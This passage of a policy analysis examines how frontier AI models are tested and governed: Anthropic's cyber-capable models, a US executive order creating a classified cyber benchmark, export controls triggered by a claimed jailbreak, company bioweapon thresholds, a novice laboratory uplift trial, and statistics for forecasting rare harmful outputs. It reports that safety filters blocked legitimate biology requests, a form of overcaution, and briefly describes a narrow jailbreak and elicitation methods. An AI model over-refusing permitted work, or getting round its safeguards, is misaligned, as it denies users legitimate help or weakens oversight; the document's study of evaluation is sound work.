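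Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction either. A footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks. Under that policy, Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low, based on its findings about chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It limited access because of the results of cyber tests, which the policy did not tie to a release decision.

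A better rule could name an ability and require the tester to show that the test allows scores higher than the model's. If it doesn't, the tester would have to use a harder test. Somebody would have to keep building harder tests, and AISI is already developing new simulations with active defenders.

Anthropic instead had the model search real software for previously unknown flaws. This kind of test has no maximum score, and the model can't succeed by remembering a published answer. It can also be cheap, since a thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000. But the number of flaws found depends on the software and the length of the search, so a legislator can't easily set a pass mark in advance.

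The results are also hard for outsiders to check. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that others can later confirm it had them in April. Experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. But curl's team accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had listed as confirmed.

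## The United States order on testing for cyber ability

Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US government set up its own procedure for testing models like it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). An executive order instructs federal agencies, and most of this one concerns defending computer systems. Section 3 covers testing new AI models, which is voluntary for companies.

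### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

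The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may happen well before the public release. For Mythos Preview, a full 30-day period would have started in early March, less than two weeks after Anthropic's staff began using the model. The government would have tested an early version that was weaker than the one the partners received.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump probably could not have created such a requirement by order. A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let a president force companies to submit their models. President Biden had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 for AI testing in 2023, but they thought the Act was poorly suited to this because Congress wrote it to secure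 supplies for national defence. They recommended a voluntary test two or three weeks before release, using publicly disclosed evaluations.

The order answers the four choices that every test rule makes only in part:

| Choice | What the order settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a threshold on the government's benchmark | Where the threshold lies, and what to do about developers who don't volunteer |
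| Which abilities | Cyber abilities | All other dangers |
| How to test | A classified benchmark and up to 30 days' access | Tools, computing budget and number of attempts, at least in public |
| What follows | The government helps choose the first outside users | What to do if a model seems too dangerous to release |

Because coverage depends on a test result, a developer can't know before training whether a model will be covered, though it could under a compute threshold. This matters less for a rule about release than for one about training, since the model already exists by the time of release. But the developer still has to plan the release without knowing whether a government review will come first.

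The order is weakest on what happens after a test finds a danger. If the NSA found that a model could break into most banks, agencies would have a few weeks to warn the banks, but the order gives nobody the power to delay the release. Semafor sees this head start as the arrangement's real use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also mentions earlier detection as a possible benefit. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Thirty days may be enough time to run an existing test but is probably too short to build a new one.

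### The export controls of June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, and seven weeks before the benchmark was due, the government restricted two models separately from the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it would need a licence to supply its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

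An administration official gave the government's reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June. Another company had claimed that it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards against misuse. The government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until it had strengthened its own defences. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official, possibly the same one, who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

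Anthropic disputes that there was much of a problem. It says the letter gave no details and the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards, and none had found a method that bypassed them broadly. Anthropic has an interest in making the problem look small, but the government published no evidence that would let an outsider judge how serious it was.

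The dispute was about safeguards, while the order's benchmark is meant to measure ability. A jailbreak lets more people use a model's existing ability to attack computers, but doesn't increase that ability. Even if the benchmark had been ready in June, a score on it would not have shown how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. DW reports that Lutnick's letter tied the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks. Fable 5 came back with safeguards that switched users to weaker models more often. That may have reduced the risk, but the government did not publish results showing that the model had failed a test in June and passed it in July.

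### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had told the government they were taking part.

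OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, had not crossed the "critical" threshold for cyber ability in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because such thresholds can't account for every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It also wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the preview began.

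### A framework that the public can't read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). White House staff went through the framework with invited companies the next day.

Outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios for its 4 August report, *Scoop* (2026), that the framework covers closed models (ones that users can't download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several offices conduct the review and encouraged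 companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it, as described in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The nonprofit then narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

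On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the 30 withheld records total 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

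### Ability as the trigger

The order has an advantage over compute thresholds because it covers models according to what they can do. If the developer submitted it, a cyber benchmark would catch a small model that had gained its cyber ability from targeted training, which a compute threshold would miss. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticises the order for leaving the tests voluntary but thinks it contains the beginnings of a workable system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in a summary, calls the benchmark a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order.

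The agencies can also revise the benchmark without a new law, and they will need to do so often because models' cyber ability is growing fast. If only the best model crosses a threshold this year, most new models may cross it next year.

The NSA could then leave the threshold where it was or raise it to keep pace with the best models. Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete an attack on a small company network without human help. In early April, Mythos Preview was the only model that AISI had seen do this in its simulation, but by next year a cheap model from a small company might manage it. The threshold would cover that model only if the NSA had not raised it. Raising it makes sense if defences have improved, or if equally capable models are already so widespread that reviewing another would achieve little. Otherwise, the cheap model would be as dangerous as Mythos Preview was.

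The order describes a benchmark threshold that could stay constant, but "state-of-the-art" in the framework suggests one that rises as models improve. Axios' sources expect that many companies with less advanced systems won't be covered.

The framework also excludes open models, which anyone can download. A developer can't take such a model back once it is released, so the exclusion removes review where a mistake would be hardest to correct. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework.

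The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants developers to disclose any system that reaches the state-of-the-art level on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better estimate of what customers will get, but Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner did, and someone could have stolen or misused it during that time. A quick test early on and a full one near release would address both concerns but would mean more work for everyone.

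### One danger out of several

The benchmark covers cyber ability, the danger that had just appeared, and Section 3 contains no test for the other dangers that Anderljung and colleagues had listed, such as biological weapons. The drafters had good reason to put cyber ability first, since they knew that models already had it and testers could already measure it. But a rule that adds a test for each danger only after a model has demonstrated it will always come too late to test the first such model.

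A cyber threshold may still bring models that are good at biology to the government's attention. Ruan and colleagues found that models' test scores largely reflect one general ability, so a model that crosses the cyber threshold is probably also among the best at biology. However, the order directs the testers to look only at its cyber abilities, and a model trained specially for biology could stay below the threshold.

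### What needs to be secret

Some secrecy is necessary. If a developer had the benchmark's tasks, it could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would no longer measure how well the model does on unfamiliar software. A good cyber test may also include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or attack methods that the NSA would rather keep secret. In the government's defence, Semafor argues that nobody yet has a good method for certifying models as safe, so the government isn't hiding one.

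These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but not the whole framework. The order classifies the benchmark but does not specify whether the framework should be classified too. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus and the rules. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because a developer who knew it was 50% could adjust a model that scored 52% until it scored 49%, with little change in the danger. But the government could describe the threshold in words, such as completing an attack on a small company network, so that developers know roughly what to prepare for without seeing the tasks or the exact score.

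Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could correct the 2022 scaling law and question CyberGym's results because the chart and the test were public. A classified benchmark could have similar faults, such as tasks that no model can solve or a computing budget too small to show a model's full ability.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they have the secure buildings and technical staff the work requires. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, since nobody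 can now tell whether a company qualifies. Independent assessment would add time and cost to each review, but would give outside experts a chance to catch mistakes without making the tasks public.

### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Dean Ball, who had joined Frazier in arguing for voluntary tests in May, thought by late June that the government had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. SmarterX notes that Ball helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer and was about to join OpenAI when the essay came out, though he said the views were his own.

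The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agrees with him on this. In its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. After the action against Anthropic, any company that received a request from the White House would know what might happen if it refused. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president having this power in secret, since an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested.

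The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes all licensing, but Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, says this version may be worse than an "FDA for AI". A drug regulator has to base its decisions on technical grounds tied to specific risks and follow a procedure that gives companies some idea of what to expect. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House over a jailbreak that the public heard about from the press. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also calls this the worst version of licensing, partly because the government acted after customers had started relying on the models.

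On a close reading, the export controls do not contradict the order's disclaimer, though Conner sees a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used export-control law, so it didn't need authority from the order. The disclaimer therefore gives a developer very little protection.

According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, export-control law was a strained legal basis for the action. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to information alone doesn't count as its release, and the answers a model might give in future don't exist yet. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

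The evidence for a lasting licensing system comes mainly from two cases within a month, both before the framework was finished. OpenAI said it had accepted the limited preview because that was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. It may have feared export controls or just wanted to stay on good terms with the government. A published framework would help settle the matter. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent such sharing, AISI could lose the early access that allowed it to test Mythos Preview before the model went to partners.

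Conner and Londoño both want Congress to take over. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Londoño wants a law limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. Under either plan, the Commerce Department would have had to make a public case against Fable 5.

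## Biological weapons thresholds in company safety frameworks

The US order has no test for biological weapons, but several AI companies test for this danger under their own policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to such frameworks, though the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

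### From a named danger to a safeguard

A company's safety framework is a set of if-then commitments. The company names a danger, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. Testers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they use safer tasks as proxies, such as written questions, planning exercises or harmless laboratory work. If the results suggest that a model has crossed the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should also commit the company to pause development or release if it can't provide those safeguards.

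Anthropic's current framework, described in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it could replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

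*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do without the model. Researchers call this difference uplift. OpenAI's wording makes the comparison explicit, but neither "meaningful" nor Anthropic's "significantly" is defined numerically. The paper adds that companies measure uplift with different tasks and criteria, so nobody can properly compare their results.

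The companies also have to decide which version of a model to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as valid for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power per answer, but OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could change the risk. Anthropic tests some models with their safeguards removed, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

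Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers not already on their lists. The low scores are not surprising, because the other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do.

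### Claude Opus 4 and the "cannot rule out" rule

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had tested the model with uplift trials, questioning by experts and several automated evaluations. These tests did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold for the safeguards, but Anthropic could not rule it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), other companies also released models with stricter safeguards that year for the same reason.

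A test for a dangerous ability can show that the model has it, show that the model lacks it, or be inconclusive. If a rule requires safeguards only when a test shows the ability, a developer benefits from a weak test, because an inconclusive result requires no safeguards. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, an inconclusive result does require safeguards, so a developer who wants to avoid them needs a test good enough to show that the model lacks the ability. This moves the burden of proof to the company that wants to release the model, although the company still decides what counts as ruling a danger out.

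Taking this precaution on doubt alone is practical because it adds safeguards, which is much less disruptive than withholding the model. For models that it treats as having CB-1 abilities, Anthropic uses automatic filters, exemptions for approved users, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. The filters also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to the model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

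### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether mid-2025 models helped novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI models. The 77 in the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off.

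The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Three of their five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered the main comparison before the trial began.

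| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence, so the main result shows no significant difference. The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant when all participants were counted. It finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The estimate for a typical task deserves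 less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose the statistical model for it after seeing the data.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

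"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to choose a limit in advance and test whether the uplift is below it. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. The trial would pass with that limit, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62, but it would fail with a limit of two. A fivefold limit may be too generous for a catastrophe, because if the same number of people attempt an attack, doubling their chance of success doubles the expected number of successful attacks. A company whose framework uses only the word "significantly" can choose the limit after seeing the results.

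The AI group had access to Claude Opus 4, so the trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's May 2025 decision. The results make a very large benefit to novices unlikely. But they don't show that the safeguards were a mistake, because they can't rule out a doubling and came out nine months after the release.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials can disagree

By mid-2025, the best models were beating experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this didn't help the novices more. Experts write the test questions using the correct technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For one of the core tasks, the AI group placed its first orders sooner than the other group, but got them right no more often because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

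Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. People with AI and people without it both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

A model can also be very good at one stage of a project and hardly affect the outcome. Suppose novices succeed at planning half the time and at the manual work one time in ten, so 5% of them finish. If a model raises their success at planning to 90% but doesn't help with the manual work, 9% will finish. The model would do very well on a written planning test. In a trial with 77 people in each group, about seven people with the model would finish, compared with four without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

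The trial may also understate the danger. Four in ten members of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and more practised users might have benefited more, but people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. The same model may also help an expert more than a novice, because an expert can catch errors that a novice would miss. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as an estimate of the worst case. However, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to.

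### Forecasting uplift from older trials

The trial was out of date by the time it was published. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants could use them only for the last part. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later. No company could repeat an eight-week trial that also takes months of preparation and analysis for every model it releases.

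Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift for new models from trials of older ones. They define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and predict it with

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift, each B is the model's score on a standard benchmark, and each β says how much a change in that score changes the uplift. Researchers would estimate the β values from past trials. For a minor new version, a developer would then need only the benchmark scores, which are cheap to get. It would run a new human trial as an occasional check, or when the forecast exceeded a level set in advance.

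The main obstacle is the shortage of trials. With five benchmarks, a forecaster would need well over five comparable trials to estimate the β values reliably, and the companies' existing trials use different methods, often with few participants and no control group. The forecast would also miss further progress once models saturated a benchmark. Because the formula is a straight line fitted to older models, it would not predict a sudden jump in how useful a model is, so it suits small updates much better than the large steps that worry people most.

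### The higher threshold in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic's policy left the next level of danger undefined because it was too far from the models of the day. By November 2025 the definition included the ability to raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one, according to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists another update to the threshold for new weapons. The current wording is about replacing a scarce specialist, which is easier to test because testers can compare generalists who use the model with specialists.

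The policy changed in February 2026. A third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, *Section 2*, describes a shift from ruling thresholds in or out to judging overall risk. This may be more realistic when models score near the maximum on many tests, but it gives outsiders fewer criteria for checking a decision.

In practice, the lower threshold, CB-1, now has little effect on decisions. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 abilities partly because they are more capable than earlier models it already treated that way. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic still concluded only that the model "may cross" CB-1.

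For CB-2, Anthropic treats two automated tests as early indicators and relies more on human judgement, so passing them isn't enough. On the first test, a design and prediction problem that 57 skilled people had also attempted, Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of them, meeting the first of two marks Anthropic had set. It also passed the mark on the second test. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. No expert gave it a 4. The chemistry experts disagreed widely, with two rating it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0.

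Another exercise, on protecting a crop from disease, produced less reassuring results. Five biologists, each working with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to develop a plan. The two teams with a relevant specialist did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, but it decided that the model did not reach CB-2, because it rarely produced new ideas, its strategic judgement was poor, and it sometimes misreported published findings and gave overconfident estimates. The exercise had too few teams to settle whether the model reached CB-2.

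Anthropic has become less sure of these decisions. In its June system card for Mythos 5, copied in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic found that the model was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic therefore restricted more kinds of biological research on Mythos 5 than on weaker models, without declaring that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It chose these extra safeguards at its own discretion, whereas the rule for Opus 4 attached a formal consequence to doubt.

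On 22 September, Anthropic again treated a model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities and applied the wider safeguards. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also said that month it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Trials with novices provide little evidence about how much models could help such scientists.

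In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. It released the model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from another 16-hour exercise. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new.

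Mowshowitz agrees with the decision because the improvement looked modest and probably didn't take the model over the threshold. He objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have triggered CB-2. He expects that one day a model will make a sudden, large advance or someone will find a way around the current weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

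Mythos Preview gives this doubt some support, because counts of minor crashes alone would not have revealed its jump in cyber ability. A biology test could miss a similar change if it measured how much time a model saves but not whether a team still needs a specialist. Anthropic's case that its models are below CB-2 rests on a short list of weaknesses, so the company could state in advance which results would show that a model had overcome them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, recommends new tests for CB-2, larger exercises with people, and risk assessments by independent groups. As far as MCNAIR's reviewers know, Anthropic last added an automated CB-2 test in May 2026, before releasing Mythos 5.

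## Abilities that tests miss or that are added after testing

When Anthropic decides that a model is below CB-2, it is claiming that the model can't do certain things. Tests give much stronger evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If a model writes one working exploit, and testers confirm that it didn't remember a published answer or use a loophole in the test, they know that it can write exploits. If it fails, they know only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that amount of computing time. To prove that the model can't write exploits, they would have to rule out every other way of getting it to do so, including ways that nobody has thought of yet.

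### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose a model succeeds at some task once in 100 attempts on average. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.99^n, so a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

A tester who has seen only failures can work out the highest success rate that is still plausible. At the usual 95% confidence, this is the rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

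(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the answer is close to 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated network attack. Even if all ten had failed, the true success rate could plausibly have been one in four. More attempts cost more money. Anthropic's searches for flaws in an operating system cost up to $20 a run. At that price, testing one ability in one way with 10,000 runs would cost up to $200,000.

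The calculation also holds only if later users work the way the testers did. Suppose a task requires a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs, and the testers didn't provide one. The model might fail 10,000 times in testing and then succeed half the time for a user who adds the tool. More attempts reduce the chance of missing a rare success, but they don't reveal abilities that depend on tools or methods the testers didn't try.

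Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. It also made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. Based on these results, earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

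### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Users send a popular model billions of requests a day, far more than any tester can try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small samples of requests to forecast the worst results in much larger samples. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Models generate text partly at random, so a request that is refused 9,999 times in 10,000 can still get a harmful answer. Testers can use these probabilities to see which failed requests came closest to producing the behaviour.

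Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n requests. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are positive constants, fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. OpenAI's formula for HumanEval has the same form, with training compute in place of the number of requests.

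Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The logarithm of that chance has shrunk by a third, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a chance of about one in 60.

For the main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, including samples as small as 100, 72% were that close. The average error across these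 combinations was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. Forecasts from Jones and colleagues' method were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of only the worst ones.

They also forecast the combined risk from many requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

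These forecasts hold only if later requests resemble the ones in the sample, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from a sample of 1,000 to a day's use of a popular model is an increase of a millionfold or more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a similar method, but over a much smaller increase. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70%.

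Jones and colleagues mostly tested whether models would give out information or choose a harmful option, not whether they could carry out a difficult task. In principle, testers could apply the method to an ability such as writing exploits if they could make enough attempts and score each one, but they would still be measuring the model with one set of tools.

### What people can add to a finished model

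A model's abilities can grow without any change to its original training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as better prompts, web browsing, extra fine-tuning and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating each one's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than twenty. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

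These gains make compute thresholds less reliable. Suppose a rule sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25. If a technique improves the model's performance on a task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model will do as well on that task as an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Users would then have the ability that the threshold was meant to catch, even though the model's training compute was below the threshold.

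In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call such improvements non-model gains because they don't come from a better base model. They argue that these gains make tests before release less informative.

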